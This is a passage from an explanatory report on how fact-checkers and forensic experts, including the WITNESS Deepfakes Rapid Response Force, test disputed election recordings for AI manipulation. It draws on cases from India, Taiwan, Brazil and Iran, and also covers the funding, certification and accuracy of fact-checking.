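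Article 50 also leaves out many of the people who spread deepfakes, because the Act does not treat someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer. If such a person makes a deepfake of a candidate and posts it unlabelled, the market surveillance authority has no disclosure duty to enforce against them. The candidate would have to report the post to the platform, and could go to a dispute body if the platform left it up.

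## Fact-checkers and forensic experts without legal power

When no authority has a duty to rule on a recording, journalists and fact-checkers often test it themselves. They cannot order anyone to remove or correct a post, so their findings have an effect only if readers, editors or platforms accept them. For the hardest cases, some turn to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts that the human rights organisation WITNESS launched in March 2023.

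### How the Rapid Response Force tests a file

Local journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders can submit files to the Force. A politician who wants a recording tested would have to persuade one of them to submit it, whereas a Taiwanese candidate can go directly to the police. WITNESS sends each file to specialists in universities and detection companies, and several teams can test it separately. The pilot drew on about 40 experts, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

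The experts run detectors and then look or listen for themselves. A Brazilian laboratory examined a video that seemed to show Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, suggesting that he planned to criminalise Hezbollah. It found that his watch changed model during the video, his face moved unnaturally and a flag in the room was distorted (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2026).

Most submissions are sound recordings, and even if a detector finds no trace of AI in one, a human impersonator may have done the voice. Experts therefore compare the recording with authentic samples of the speaker. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes two Bolivian cases. In one, a team cloned the voice of the businessman Marcelo Claure and compared the clone with the leaked audio. In the other, a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker helped confirm that a recording of former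 president Evo Morales was authentic. Such comparisons take scarce expertise and work less well for people who have seldom spoken in public.

Human review also catches false positives. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video presented as evidence in a case against protesters. The experts explained that the software had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle added to point out a detail. Their finding probably helped the prosecution, although WITNESS supports human rights defenders.

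The experts grade their conclusions with phrases such as "very likely fake" and may decline to reach one. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that some refused to assess files of very poor quality. For example, detectors were useless on a blurry video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine. A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, in which a military leader seemed to order attacks on civilians, also remained unresolved because the detectors had not been trained on walkie-talkie audio. WITNESS rewrites the experts' results in plain language for the fact-checkers, including what the tests could not establish.

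In *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS promises "timely" analysis but sets no deadline. For Brazil's October 2026 elections, it set up its first regional force, with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts, according to its *Reality Check*. It announced the force on 24 September, ten days before the first round.

### Real recordings called fake

About a third of the cases submitted to the Force involve authentic media wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). The accusers include politicians and people who are merely confused.

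In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own campaign speech as a deepfake. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) points out that the event had a large crowd, a sign language interpreter and several cameras filming from different angles, which would have been almost impossible to fake at the time. Leaked phone calls rarely come with so much supporting evidence. Wojciak and anlen say that proving a recording authentic is far harder than finding signs of manipulation, because experts need to know the local context as well as the file.

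WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives figures for the Force's first two years:

| Share of cases | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 64% | Audio recordings (31% were videos and 5% images) |
| 36% | Cases in which advanced detectors gave no reliable result |
| 33% | Cases in which experts also used other methods, such as metadata or tracing related accounts |

These figures come from disputed files that a journalist or campaigner could not settle alone, so they exaggerate how often detectors fail on ordinary posts. But election commissions and courts also receive mostly disputed files, so the Force's caseload is a better guide for them than a laboratory test. The 36% is also not an error rate, because it leaves out the experts' confident mistakes, which nobody may ever discover.

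Cristina Tardáguila, founder of the Brazilian fact-checking group Lupa, told Agência Brasil (2026) that the vast majority of what fact-checkers examine turns out to be false or misleading. This is partly because they pick claims that already look suspicious. As a result, they rarely publish confirmation that a disputed recording is real, which is what the person who made it needs.

### The Thiagarajan clips

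In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling party, the BJP, in the state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings that seemed to be of Palanivel Thiagarajan. Thiagarajan was the finance minister in the state government, which the rival DMK party ran. In one clip, 26 seconds long and very noisy, a voice accuses DMK members of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the other, 56 seconds long and much clearer, the voice disparages the DMK and praises the BJP.

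Thiagarajan called the noisy clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated". After the clear clip came out he blamed a "blackmail gang", as South First's *'Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,' says PTR; deems new audio a 'deepfake'* (2023) reported. Annamalai replied that he was ready to prove his recording genuine, according to Swarajya, a right-leaning magazine. No court tested either claim at that point, so the news site Rest of World gave both clips to the Force. Three teams examined them, with results that the site published in Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023):

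| Team | Noisy clip | Clear clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive, though the voice sounded as if AI might have made it | Authentic; its software gave 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then less well, perhaps because of noise | Authentic for its whole length |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

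The finding on the clear clip is strong because the teams reached it in different ways. The Naples researchers compared it with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches. Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that were hard for speech generators to imitate. DeepMedia argued that no current system could produce English in that southern Indian accent so faithfully. DeepMedia's argument is weaker now because it depended on what generators could do in 2023.

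Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they share the same weaknesses. If each team passed one fake in ten as genuine and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would pass only one fake in a thousand. But detectors are often trained on similar material, and if none of the three teams had used enough southern Indian speech, one convincing fake could fool them all. The Naples comparison reduces this risk because it used Thiagarajan's own voice.

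Reality Defender took the missing words in the noisy clip as a sign that a voice converter had failed to pronounce them. The Naples team also saw a mismatch but thought that noise might explain it. Noise might also explain the distortions cited as proof of a deepfake in the analysis that Thiagarajan published. It therefore remained unclear whether this clip, which contained the more serious accusation, was authentic. Even a firm finding that the voice was Thiagarajan's would not have shown that anyone stole $3.6 billion.

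Rest of World published the results in July, more than two months after the clips appeared. By then Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry and moved to information technology. The experts could not demand the original recordings or question whoever had made them, and no one had admitted to being the source.

### How fact-checkers combine their evidence

The Taiwan FactCheck Center, which had about as many kinds of evidence as the Force, starts by looking for the original. Li's *Seeing is not believing* describes its work on the altered video in which Lai Ching-te seemed to praise two rivals. The Center found the original footage and noticed that his lips did not match the altered words, and outside experts said that AI tools could have made or changed the voice. The Center could therefore be certain that the quotation was false, but it remained cautious about how someone had faked it.

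Another video showed Chinese leader Xi Jinping telling Taiwanese voters to cherish their right to vote. The Center traced it to 2018 news footage in which Xi talked mainly about talent and innovation, and found a thin line across his forehead where someone had altered his face. One of the earliest accounts to post the video regularly mocked Xi. Other users then reposted it with text presenting it as support for particular candidates. A detector cannot show that a joke has been reposted as a false claim.

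When no original exists, the Center has to rely on others. For the fake Ko Wen-je recording, it reported the Investigation Bureau's finding. It also uses tools from the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Institute for Information Industry, according to *2024 Presidential Election* (Chou, 2023). Both institutes have close ties to the government. That does little harm when they analyse a fake from China, but it would be awkward if they had to analyse a leaked tape that incriminated a minister.

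Indian fact-checkers combined evidence in a similar way when checking a supposed phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. Logically Facts noticed robotic voices and an unnaturally repeated name, then had a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur check the clip with the institute's detector. He found significant signs of AI manipulation. The Force examined what was apparently the same call and reported that overlapping voices had made detection harder.

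Detection is getting harder as generators improve. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that Lupa and FAAP, a Brazilian university, found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, and that detectors often missed them. Hany Farid, one of the best-known forensic experts, said in a July interview that deepfakes were evading tools he had created (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026).

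### Certification without a regulator

Anyone can call themselves a fact-checker. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of an American journalism school called the Poynter Institute, tries to separate serious organisations from the rest. The five commitments in its code are to fairness and non-partisanship, and to openness about sources, funding, methods and corrections.

An applicant submits evidence that it meets the code. An outside assessor, often a journalism academic, checks this against a list of criteria, and the network's advisory board votes on the application. The applicant must name every source that provides 5% or more of its income. The network does not accept organisations if a state or political party controls their editorial work. Certified members must renew their certification, and the public can complain about them.

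The process tests how an organisation works but does not recheck a sample of its verdicts for accuracy. It is also a weak test of forensic skill, since a group can meet every criterion without employing anyone who understands detectors. Some of the board's members run fact-checking organisations themselves, which gives them relevant knowledge but also means the profession is partly judging itself. For years the certificate was valuable mainly because Meta required it from the fact-checkers it paid.

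### Who pays

Oren Etzioni, an American computer scientist, started the non-profit TrueMedia.org, a short-lived free service, to help people identify political deepfakes before the 2024 elections. Users submitted a file, and the site ran it through its own detectors and those of several companies. In November 2024 the Indian news site The Wire used it on four clips that seemed to incriminate the opposition politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole. According to Candid.Technology, the service found substantial evidence of AI in three and little in the fourth, which lasted only five seconds. Ajit Pawar, Sule's cousin and a political opponent, had said he recognised the voices.

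TrueMedia.org, funded largely by Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, closed in January 2025 and released its code. Etzioni had built the project around one election year, so the closure does not prove that a funder had lost interest. But journalists lost a tool they had come to use, and the released code will become outdated if nobody retrains it.

Other fact-checkers have relied on money from the platforms whose content they examine. Meta stopped paying American fact-checkers in 2025, and its partners elsewhere have had to plan for the possibility that it will stop paying them too. Full Fact, the main British fact-checking charity, said in October 2025 that Google had stopped supporting it, after giving it more than £1 million the year before. Latam Chequea, a network of fact-checkers in 21 Latin American countries, appealed to funders for help around the time Meta's American programme ended.

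Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) reports growing political, legal and economic pressure on fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. The charity published more than 750 fact-checks and related items in 2025. Over 40 organisations in 30 countries have used its AI tools to monitor claims, so cutting its budget could affect fact-checking well outside Britain.

Funders can influence fact-checking without giving instructions. Fact-checkers who need a platform's money may hesitate to criticise its labelling, and foundations can favour topics that concern them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center tells readers that donors do not influence its checks, but outsiders would find that hard to verify. The Force has a different conflict of interest. The companies that test files for it also sell detectors, so a confident public finding advertises their product. University teams working on the same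 file provide some check.

### Accuracy, agreement and the charge of bias

Studies of fact-checkers mostly test whether they agree with each other, because there is seldom an independent record of the truth. In 2023 Lee and colleagues compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American sites, had checked. The ratings differed on 228 of them, mainly because the sites use different scales. After adjusting for this, the researchers found one real contradiction.

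In 2018, Chloe Lim compared the ratings of PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement, and when they did, they agreed well on statements that were plainly true or false but poorly on those in between. In a 2021 experiment by Allen and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 207 news articles, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement. Small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with the professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

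These results are compatible because two organisations that both choose to investigate a viral hoax will usually call it false, while people who must rate every article they are given face more ambiguous cases. None of the three studies examined findings that a recording is AI-generated. Good experts can disagree about the technical evidence for such findings, as they did over the noisy Thiagarajan clip.

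Accusations that fact-checkers are politically biased come mostly from American conservatives. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota provided some evidence for this view in 2011, when he found that PolitiFact had rated Republican politicians' statements false about three times as often as Democrats'.

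The ratio alone cannot establish bias, because the two parties may not have made false statements equally often, and PolitiFact did not pick statements at random. A 2024 study by Mosleh and colleagues tried to separate bias from differences in behaviour among ordinary Twitter users. Those who had shared pro-Trump hashtags in 2020 were later suspended much more often than those who had shared pro-Biden ones, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or only Republicans, rated the sites. A neutral rule can therefore produce unequal outcomes. Fact-checkers could still be biased in choosing what to check, and Lim's finding that two leading organisations rarely chose the same statements shows how much discretion they have.

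### Working without compulsion

Independent experts can examine governments' claims without asking permission. In June 2025, after Israel's foreign minister shared a video of the attack on Evin Prison, several of the Force's forensic teams analysed it, according to Tech Policy Press. No Israeli or Iranian official would have been a credible judge of that video. The experts can also tell the public when they do not know whether content is AI-generated, whereas an inconclusive Taiwanese police report has no legal effect on a platform.

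But experts can test only what people give them. The Force received the supposed Morales call as a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device, and re-recording it had destroyed some of the traces that detectors need. An American litigant could have demanded the original. Fact-checkers also cannot see how far a post has spread unless platforms let them. Full Fact wants the British government to secure access to platform data for accredited fact-checkers. It has also called for stronger powers for the Electoral Commission and a statutory unit to coordinate responses to false information.

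Independence does not guarantee trust either. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, more people distrusted than trusted each institution they were asked about, except government department websites.

Since independent experts have no official status, impostors can imitate them. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) documents two attempts to discredit authentic press photographs from Tehran. In one, after a strike on 1 March, an X user posted "heatmaps" that supposedly proved that Erfan Kouchari's pictures of the victims were AI-generated. Two specialists who reviewed the heatmaps doubted that they were real forensic output, and one thought AI had made them. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari published his unedited pictures beside the edited ones, but later deleted the post.

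Eight days after the strike, an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute disputed the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in the city. It had run real forensic software on a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the results did not apply to the original picture. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary image compression, but many Iranians abroad already believed the photograph was fake.
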